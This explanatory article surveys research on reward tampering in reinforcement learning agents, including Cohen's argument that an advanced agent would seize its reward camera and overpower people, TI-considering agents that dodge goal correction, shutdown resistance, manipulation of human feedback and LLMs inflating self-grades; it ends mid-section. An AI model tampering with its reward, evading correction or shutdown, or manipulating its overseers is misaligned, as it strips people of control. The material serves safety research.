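# Agent designs claimed to avoid the incentive to intervene in their own reward

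## The argument that reward-seeking agents would take over their own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Designers choose the rewards to mark something they want, such as a won game or a cured patient. But the agent gets only the number, which some physical process has to produce and deliver. In reward intervention, or reward tampering, the agent takes control of that process instead of doing the task that the reward stands for. An older word for this is wireheading, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

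In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would intervene in the provision of those rewards and seize control of anything that could threaten their supply, including people. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen explained that "sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the infrastructure that people would need to stop the agent. He does not make the same claim about agents with only human-level ability. The argument does not apply to an agent for which any of the six assumptions fails, and Cohen has urged other researchers to design such agents.

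### Actions, rewards and beliefs

Cohen and Marcus Hutter, writing in The Conversation, date the reinforcement learning problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure the most. Giving a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. The doctor doesn't know at first how the treatments affect patients and has to learn this while treating them, so some choices serve partly to gather information. Chess programs don't have this problem, because programmers can give them the rules. Nobody can write out the rules of the real world, so an agent acting in it has to learn what its actions do.

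A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from its history. A world-model is a hypothesis that predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. The agents in Cohen's argument keep many world-models at once and give each a weight, which is their degree of belief in it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write the rule for changing these weights, Bayes' rule, as

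w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) × ν(history)

where w(ν) is the weight of a model ν before any evidence and ν(history) is the probability that ν gave to what then happened. Models that predicted well gain weight at the expense of models that predicted badly. To judge a plan, the agent works out how much reward each model predicts from it and averages the answers by weight. That average is the plan's expected reward.

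The horizon is the stretch of future over which the agent counts reward. Designers can end it after a fixed number of steps or discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. An agent with a short horizon is called myopic. It may still learn from its whole past, since designers can choose the horizon separately from how far back the agent's data go.

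### The box and the camera

In the central example of the 2022 article, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, and the number is always right. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explained that the box removes the problem of measuring what we value, so any trouble that remains must have another source.

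Cohen's interviewers asked why the designers could not simply tell the agent to make the world better. He answered that an agent's program turns actions and observations into choices, and that he had seen no convincing account of where to put a sentence in such a program so that the agent would do what the sentence means. Language models do now act on written instructions, but Cohen described them to the Center for AI Policy as a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning. Wherever rewards shaped the model, the question of what it took those rewards to represent still arises.

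After a while, the agent has a record of rewards that either a distal or a proximal model could explain. On the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, so it comes from the state of the world that we care about. On the proximal model, reward equals the number that the camera detects, the physical signal that conveys that state. (Other proximal models locate the reward further in, at a wire or a memory cell.) Cohen took the terms from a puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates it with a toad whose brain cells fire when a worm passes. The puzzle is what makes the firing a sign of the worm rather than of the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina. The agent faces a similar question about its reward and will act on its answer.

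Past data cannot show whether the distal or the proximal model is correct. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the number on the box matches the number the camera reads at every step. Both models then assign the same probability to each past reward, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. If an agent starts with nine times as much weight on the distal model as on the proximal one, that ratio will be the same after a million readings.

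In the interview, Cohen considered whether the designers could break the tie by holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards do not count. A slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever the button is up, fits the new data just as well. He allowed that enough such interventions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and said he would like people to find out whether they would.

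The argument requires only ordinary physical interventions. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, from the University of Oxford, describes a camera that detects human smiles. The corresponding experiment is to glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay restates the assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to a takeover. In plain words they are:

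1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent probably has no large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. An experiment to tell the two models apart costs little, whichever of them is true.
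5. If no theoretical argument can rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably bring it about. The achievement that matters here is control over the reward and over anything that threatens it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

To defend the assumption about hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that talks with depressed patients. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it were at least as good at guessing the causes of a patient's distress. He also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To score well, it has to spend the early rounds of each game finding out what earns points. These examples suggest that a very capable agent will probably investigate where its reward comes from. The argument relies on the separate assumption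 about bias to conclude that the agent will seriously consider a source as odd as the camera.

Cohen stresses that this assumption holds in some settings and fails in others. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, a model in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is far simpler than one with a planet, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records the wins, so the agent would spend no effort on the longer hypothesis. An agent that does useful work among computers and cameras has to model such things anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen also argues that an agent that rejects, without evidence, a hypothesis people find reasonable is dogmatic, and that this dogmatism would make it less competent elsewhere. The argument rests on plausibility, and its conclusion could change for the same agent if its designers delivered the reward in another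 way.

The experiment may need only a sheet of paper with a number written on it. The agent puts the paper between the box and the camera and observes which number it receives as reward. It receives the number on the paper, because the machinery delivers whatever number the camera reads, and this refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model. Cohen and colleagues make this point when they write that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied us, and that "no observation can refute that."

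From then on the agent maximizes the number that the camera records. Putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera would not work for long, since people would notice, remove the paper and switch the agent off. Over a long horizon, the best plan is to put the camera beyond anyone's reach. The assumption about a rich range of actions is needed for such a plan to exist, and the assumption about weaker opponents is needed for the agent to carry it out against people who object. The plan has no natural end. If more energy can cut the chance of ever losing the maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent will use it, even if that means building defences against comets. Cohen and Hutter infer that we would compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

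The same reasoning predicts that an agent too weak to resist being shut down will leave its reward alone, because tampering would lead people to shut it down. The fact that a weak agent doesn't tamper is therefore poor evidence that a more capable one wouldn't.

Cohen thought other reward-seeking agents would make unreliable guards, because the advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. The interviewers suggested setting two equally capable agents against each other, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Cohen thought this balance would be unstable, since any small advantage, such as in winning the trust of the people who listen to both, could decide the contest.

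### When the experiment pays

Suppose that honest work gives the agent a reward of 0.7 per step, that the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the proximal model, and that a decisive experiment means a one-time loss of 0.6 in reward. If the distal model is right, the agent goes back to work and has lost 0.6. If the proximal model is right, the agent can arrange to see a 1 at every later step, a gain of 0.3 each time. Before the experiment, the expected gain is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per later step. With n steps remaining, the experiment increases expected total reward when 0.03n is greater than 0.6, so when more than 20 steps remain.

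For a belief p, an honest reward r and a cost c, the condition is n > c / (p(1 − r)), where n is the number of further steps. If the belief falls to one in a thousand, the agent needs more than 2,000 further steps, and at one in a billion it needs more than 2 billion. At one step per second, 2,000 steps take about half an hour and 2 billion take about 63 years. If there is no fixed end and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ per step, their weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the threshold of 20 steps becomes a γ above 20/21, or about 0.952.

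The example favors tampering because it assumes that nobody interferes once the agent has its reward of 1. Africa and Ting assume the same in a short proof about an agent that already knows how its reward works. They assume a tampering action that is available in every state and yields the maximal reward of 1, while actions directed at the task yield at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that tampers at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn. One that does the task now and acts optimally afterwards earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, or 0.3 with the numbers above, however steeply the agent discounts the future. This result depends mostly on the assumptions. Because the tampering action is always available, nobody can take it away, so the proof doesn't address who controls the reward.

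Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, rewarding each with the grade it gave its own answer. When Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure of quality as the reward, both figures were about 0.20. The grade was one of the model's ordinary outputs, so the model did not have to discover a hidden channel or defeat an overseer to raise its reward. The result supports the proof but does not test the six assumptions.

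### Premises outside the list

Two premises are so basic to the argument that they do not appear among the six. The agent learns its goal from a signal, and it picks its actions to maximize expected reward. A designer can deny the former by writing the goal into the agent, and the latter by building an agent that chooses in some other way. (Some critics doubt that training would ever produce an agent that seeks reward, which is a question about real networks.)

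Cohen has since conceded that another premise was missing. In an appendix to his follow-up essay, he considers an agent that stops receiving its reward and knows it. The distal and proximal models will never again differ in anything the agent can observe, so it has no experiment to run. It does best to maximize the average of the two, which in the example means putting a 1 in front of the camera and also raising the number on the box. The argument therefore requires a decisive experiment to be possible as well as low-cost. Cohen excuses the omission on the technicality that a nonexistent experiment has infinite cost.

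The essay also gives his deliberately optimistic estimates of how often each assumption will fail among very advanced agents whose builders don't try to avoid it. He gives a 40% chance that the assumption that agents rationally weigh the downsides of learning will fail in at least 40% of them. He gives a 25% chance that the assumption about bias will fail in at least 35%, and a 30% chance that the assumption that experiments have little downside will fail in at least 30%. He thinks there is only a 10% chance that every one of these agents will break at least one assumption. These figures are one author's judgement, but they show where he expects the argument to be weakest.

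*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to long-term planning agents in general, saying they have an incentive to thwart human control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2022 article for its analysis of the limiting case, in which an advanced agent intervenes in its own reward.

The table pairs each design with the premise it is meant to violate. Cohen made the pairings for the boxed, short-horizon, pessimistic and quantilizing agents. The agent in the top row comes from *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

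| Design | How it chooses | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed present reward function | Scores possible futures with the reward function it has now | That it maximizes whatever reward it will later receive (unlisted) |
| Agent with a known utility function | Maximizes a score over histories or states that its designers wrote in | That it learns its goal from a signal (unlisted) |
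| Agent that infers a utility function from people | Works out what human actions aim at, then pursues that | No large bias against the proximal model (3) |
| Agent that no longer sees its reward | Maximizes the reward it would have received | That a decisive experiment is possible (unstated part of 4) |
| Boxed agent | Counts reward only until its operator leaves a sealed room | That it can gain control of the outside world (5) |
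| Short-horizon agent | Counts only the next few rewards | Cheap experiments (4) |
| Pessimistic agent | Picks the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible world-models | Rational weighing of the costs of learning (2) |
| Imitation learner | Predicts what a demonstrator would do, and does it | That it maximizes expected reward (unlisted) |
| Quantilizer | Samples at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions | Rational weighing of the costs of learning (2) |
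| Reward-seeker held close to an imitator | Maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitator | Rational weighing of the costs of learning (2) |

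## Testing for a tampering incentive with causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that a designer can use to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make hard decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behavior of machine learning systems that optimize an objective. For some designs, this method can prove that the agent could gain nothing by changing its reward process. The proof holds however capable the agent is, provided the diagram is correct.

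### Nodes and arrows

The diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a quantity whose expected value the agent maximizes. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for all other relevant variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable directly affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

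*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker. The program sees the step count but not the activity, so an information link runs from the step count to the recommendation, and an ordinary arrow runs from the recommendation to fitness.

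The diagram shows which variables can affect which others, but not by how much. Adding probabilities turns it into a model, and many models fit the same diagram. A conclusion that follows from the arrows alone holds for all of them.

### The path criterion

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could gain utility by influencing X through its decision. The formal definition compares the expected utility of an optimal policy with the expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else still followed from the decision actually made. The incentive exists if the two differ for every optimal policy.

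In a simple example, an agent can either work or edit its reward function, the program that turns states of the world into rewards. If it works, it finishes the task and receives 0.7. If it edits, the task stays undone, but the new program gives a reward of 1 in every state, so editing is the agent's best choice. To test for an incentive, we keep the decision to edit but give the reward function the content it would have had if the agent had worked. The original program gives an undone task a reward of 0, so utility drops from 1 to 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its reward function.

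*Agent Incentives* proves that nobody needs such numbers to rule an incentive out. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. (The choice of a whole policy can count as one decision, so the theorem also covers agents that act many times.)

The first half of the theorem, soundness, means that if there is no such path, no model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. The proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision does not affect X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases, the two quantities in the definition are equal.

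Completeness means that if there is such a path, at least one model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. In one such model, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility equals the last copy. The agent chooses 1, and resetting X to 0 would reduce its utility from 1 to 0. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) contains an earlier proof of both halves.

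Completeness means that no better test could be built from the arrows alone. It does not guarantee that a path in the diagram creates an incentive in a particular system, because the path may make no difference there. Everitt and colleagues, in their article on reward tampering, therefore use diagrams only to establish that an incentive is absent.

### A reward function that the agent can change

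The same article draws a standard reward maximizer over three time steps. Each step t has a world state S_t, a reward function Θ_t and a reward R_t, which is a utility node. The agent takes action A_1 after the first state and A_2 after the second. Arrows run from S_1 and A_1 to S_2. Arrows also run from S_1, A_1 and Θ_1 to Θ_2, because the agent's action may alter the reward function. The user may also correct the reward function, so another arrow runs to Θ_2 from the reward function the user intended. S_2 and Θ_2 both have arrows to R_2, and the pattern repeats for the third step.

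The action A_1 can affect the reward R_2 along two paths:

- A_1 → S_2 → R_2, where the agent changes the world and the reward function scores the result. This is what the designers want.
- A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, where the agent changes the reward function itself.

By the criterion, the second path means that tampering may increase the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues show that it does in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The agent can visit the user, which corrects the reward function, or step on special tiles that switch the sign of the reward for each object type. An optimal reward maximizer sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

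If the agent instead scores the second state with the reward function it had at the start, an arrow from Θ_1 to R_2 replaces the arrow from Θ_2 to R_2 in the diagram. The agent cannot influence Θ_1, because Θ_1 was set before it acted. In the numerical example, editing now yields 0, since the original program scores the undone task, while working still yields 0.7, so the agent works. Setting Θ_2 to its edited value would leave the utility at 0.7, so the agent no longer has an incentive to tamper with the reward function.

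A designer also has to check for indirect paths. If the later reward function will guide the agent's later actions, a path can run from Θ_2 through A_2 and S_3 to R_3. Designs that cut the direct link differ in how they deal with this indirect path.

### No reason to interfere, or no means

A path from the decision through X to the utility can be broken before X, in which case the agent cannot influence X, or after X, in which case the agent may be able to influence X but would gain nothing by it.

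*Agent Incentives* illustrates both with a program that recommends posts and maximizes clicks. The program would benefit from choosing users' original opinions, but it can't, because users hold them before they see any posts. It can affect their later opinions, which affect clicks, so it may have an incentive to manipulate them. The paper proposes rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change users' opinions, but changing them no longer increases the program's reward.

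If a design is safe only because the agent can't tamper with its reward, it may stop being safe as agents improve, since a more capable agent may find a route that the designers didn't include in the diagram. Greater ability doesn't create an incentive to tamper if the agent has no reason to do so given what it maximizes.

An agent with no incentive to change its reward function also has no incentive to preserve it, so it might free up disk space for its task by overwriting the reward program. *Agent Incentives* excludes such side effects from its definition of an incentive, even when every optimal policy has them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between incentives, which concern what optimal policies would gain from control, and intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so they can't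 help a designer decide whether one is weak enough to accept.

### When the diagram is wrong

A missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and it is easy to leave one out by mistake. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found this kind of problem in the remedy for the recommender. Engineers commonly build the model of the user from past clicks, which already reflect how posts changed people's opinions. If people reacted to posts differently, the model would predict different clicks and the program would learn to recommend different posts. The program is therefore adapting to its own influence on users, although the diagram has no path through their later opinions.

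*Agent Incentives* had warned that the predictions must exclude this influence, for example by training the model on posts offered one at a time. But the same diagram fits the system whether or not the predictions include it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules governing the chance and utility nodes don't depend on one another.

They also give an example of misidentifying the agent, in response to a doubt raised by Christiano. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward of each action and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. In a diagram with the critic as the only agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, which is the accuracy of its prediction. The criterion would then imply that the system has no incentive to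 influence either, even though the two parts together steer both. A coarser diagram that treats the two parts as a single agent choosing actions for reward includes the missing paths.

Even a correct diagram may differ from what the agent believes. An agent plans with its own world-model, and if that model contains an arrow missing from the diagram, the agent will still act on it. For example, an agent that suspects its reward depends on a stored number that somebody could alter has a reason to protect that number, even if the designers left it out of the diagram. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to expressing relations that change over time, such as when an agent connects itself to its reward computer by a new route.

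### Inferring a diagram from behavior

Kenton and colleagues propose to find the diagram by experiment instead of assuming it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start going left, which shows that its choice is a decision.

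A second kind of experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. It still adapts to changes in how its choice affects the cheese, if there is any such effect. This shows that cheese is the utility and position is only a means to it. Kenton and colleagues prove that a full set of such experiments recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always maximize expected utility and that experimenters can change the rule for every variable in ways the agents can respond to.

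When the procedure is used to test for reward intervention, the result depends heavily on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the true utility, the procedure labels the variables that affect it as utilities. In the example of the magic box and the camera, experimenters who included the number on the box but left out the camera's reading could conclude that the agent cares about the box. The procedure also usually identifies the training process as the agent rather than the trained network, because the network's policy no longer adapts.

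Without such experiments, we can learn much less from an agent's behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical program that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Doctors then use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data. For the new patients, one model gives the first treatment a 0.2 probability of success and the second 0.8, while the other model gives 0.8 and 0.4. Someone who has seen only the program's past decisions therefore can't tell which treatment it will now choose. The same problem arises with the distal and proximal models, which predict the same past rewards but different results once a sheet of paper covers the lens.

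Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but observers don't know how it changed, they can't use the agent's past behavior to rule out any of its possible decisions. The same is true if the agent's real utility may be unrelated to the utility observers measure. Observers can narrow the range of possible decisions by watching the agent in several environments or by making justified assumptions about causal structure. So good behavior in training is some evidence about an agent's world-model, but it can't establish that the agent believes the designers' diagram.

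### Do language models pursue the goal in the diagram?

The path criterion assumes an agent that maximizes the utility in the diagram. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models use their abilities toward a goal stated in the prompt. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

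A model scores 0.75 if it builds an 18 cm tower when random choices would give an average of 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 19 cm. The researchers estimated the full-use figure by testing each skill separately.

The test had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic measure and stack simulated blocks. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models were available in spring 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also didn't cover goals other than the one in the prompt, such as any that a model might have acquired in training.

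Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in grids with walls. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A causal diagram whose only utility is reaching the goal square would not represent this attraction to the key.

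Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal, though some wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, had argued that purely behavioral measures deal poorly with this kind of uncertainty and with loosely specified goals. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity at single layers, at the positions where they had read the map, its moves did not change, so they could not show that the map guided its moves.

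## Agents that judge the future by their present reward function

An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization predicts the states of the world each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed programs that could change any part of their own code, including their reward function, and that would judge the future by the goal they already had.

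### How the agent plans

In the simplest version, the agent goes through four steps each time it acts:

1. It lists the policies it could follow from now on.
2. It uses its world-model to predict the states that each policy would produce.
3. It runs its present reward function on every predicted state and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total.

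Let R(S; Θ) be the reward that function Θ gives to state S. At step k, a standard agent maximizes the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later steps t, so each state is scored by the reward function in place at that step. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function instead maximizes the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). At the next time step, it does the same with whatever reward function it has by then.

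In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, suppose there is one object of each kind. The reward per step then depends on what is in the goal area and on which function does the scoring:

| In the goal area | Initial function | Both signs positive, after the agent tampers | Function after the user corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
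| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent can choose both its row and its column, so it switches the sign for diamonds and receives 2 per step for bringing in both objects. An agent that scores the future with its present reward function can choose only among the rows of the initial column. Stepping on a sign-switching tile would waste a move. Its best result is 1 per step, for bringing in only a rock.

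This agent doesn't tamper with its reward function, but the design doesn't correct mistakes in that function either, so the agent can still fail to do what the user wants. Whether the user can fix a mistake depends on how the agent plans for its own later behavior.

### Resisting correction or ignoring it

If the user corrects its reward function, the agent will start collecting diamonds, which its present function scores at −1. Everitt and colleagues call agents that take this into account TI-considering and those that don't TI-ignoring. TI stands for time inconsistency, an agent's tendency to abandon its earlier plans when its goal changes.

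A TI-considering agent plans backward from the last step. It works out what it would do there under each reward function it might have by then, uses the answer to plan the step before, and so on back to the present. It finds that meeting the user leads to −1 per step and that avoiding the user leads to 1. So it walks around the user, leaves the tiles alone and collects rocks.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions. Being corrected therefore makes no difference to its predictions, so the agent doesn't go out of its way to prevent correction. In the grid world, the user stands on the agent's direct route out of its starting corner. The agent takes that route, gets the corrected function and collects diamonds. This result depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no reason to look for the user. If the user had stood in a far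 corner, the agent would have collected rocks.

An agent that ignores future corrections can do wasted or contradictory work. For example, it may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, once corrected, push them out again to make room for diamonds. It can't prepare for even a predictable correction. Unlike a TI-considering agent, it also won't guard its reward function against accidents.

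For the takeover argument, the TI-considering agent is the more worrying of the two, because over a long horizon, a good way to keep a reward function unchanged is to control the people who might change it. The agent would no longer have a motive to seize power in order to intervene in its own reward, but it would have a motive to seize power in order to protect its reward function.

Both results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not the reward functions the agent will have in them. For a TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next.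 Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Some common learning algorithms already differ in whether overriding the agent's actions affects what they learn. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning moves the estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best next action. Sarsa moves it toward r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next. If someone overrides that action, the override affects only Sarsa's estimate. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a fix that adds back the difference caused by the override, so that Sarsa learns as if nobody had intervened.

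Designers have to check the particular algorithm, because they can't tell how it will behave just from whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Earlier researchers had suggested that this distinction was the dividing line, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that one way of extending Sarsa to agents whose actions get modified behaves like Q-learning.

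A TI-ignoring agent may still resist being shut down. It disregards changes to its reward function, but if its world-model predicts that someone will cut its power, the predicted states get worse and it has a reason to stop that person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes a related criticism of earlier work on interruptible agents, which had to leave the agent and its shutdown signal out of the description of the world.

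Hudson's alternative lets the agent freely refuse any update to its goal, but rewards it slightly more for accepting. The reward for an action is the value the agent predicts the action would have if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. In the main example, an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it could first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1. Going straight there and accepting then earns 10.1, more than any other choice. The agent receives this reward when it chooses and doesn't count any later reward, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal.

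Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well as the original up to the first update request, and reports that the method works in grid worlds. But the method requires that every other way of blocking updates leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If the button were directly on the agent's path, the agent would have no reason to avoid pressing it.

### Tampering with the people who train the function

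Designers often train reward functions on human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand. An agent can then change its reward function through feedback tampering, which means influencing the people or the data without touching any code.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A banker's career is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and a doctor's is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is worse under either goal.

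The agent may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its reward function gives each career equal weight. It therefore avoids both parents and goes for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, it scores −0.1, while an agent that accepted the answer in advance would score 0.9.

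Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. Even when the process is unriggable, the agent can have an incentive to intervene in its reward. For example, a coin flip might decide which side an agent plays at chess, with a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want White to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

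A stronger condition rules this out. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't change. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to build one.

In direct learning, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid world, the agent visits the user as soon as it can and ignores sources it has reason to distrust. But the designers have to specify how likely each kind of feedback is for each possible intention. The agent never observes the true intention, so its data can't correct a mistake in these likelihoods, and it might dismiss a genuine correction as noise. It also has an incentive to gather more information, and might forcibly interrogate the user.

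The other approach uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that people would have given the agent if it had behaved in some harmless way. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it must instead maximize the function that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that function by doing so. In the grid world, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it goes to collect them. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

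Both approaches let an agent plan for changes in its goal without trying to steer them, but they also make the agent harder to redirect. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle much in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for what it will learn but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process. The agent then has no reason to object if people replace a learning process that has gone wrong.

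All of this assumes that the user's wishes stay the same unless somebody tampers with them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when they don't. In one example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this initial wish pushes him into it. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges his life by his original wish. The change in what Derek wants was an unintended side effect that the assistant's reward function didn't take into account.

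Updating the reward function doesn't always help. If a recommender has turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, that person may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories when the system next learns their preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one based on the preferences people would have had without the system. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often permitted the system only to do nothing.

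### Feedback on actions the agent didn't take

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tested another remedy on trained neural networks. They built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is the distance between two physical blocks on the floor, measured along one axis. Pushing one block makes the next reading wrong, and pushing the other makes all later readings wrong.

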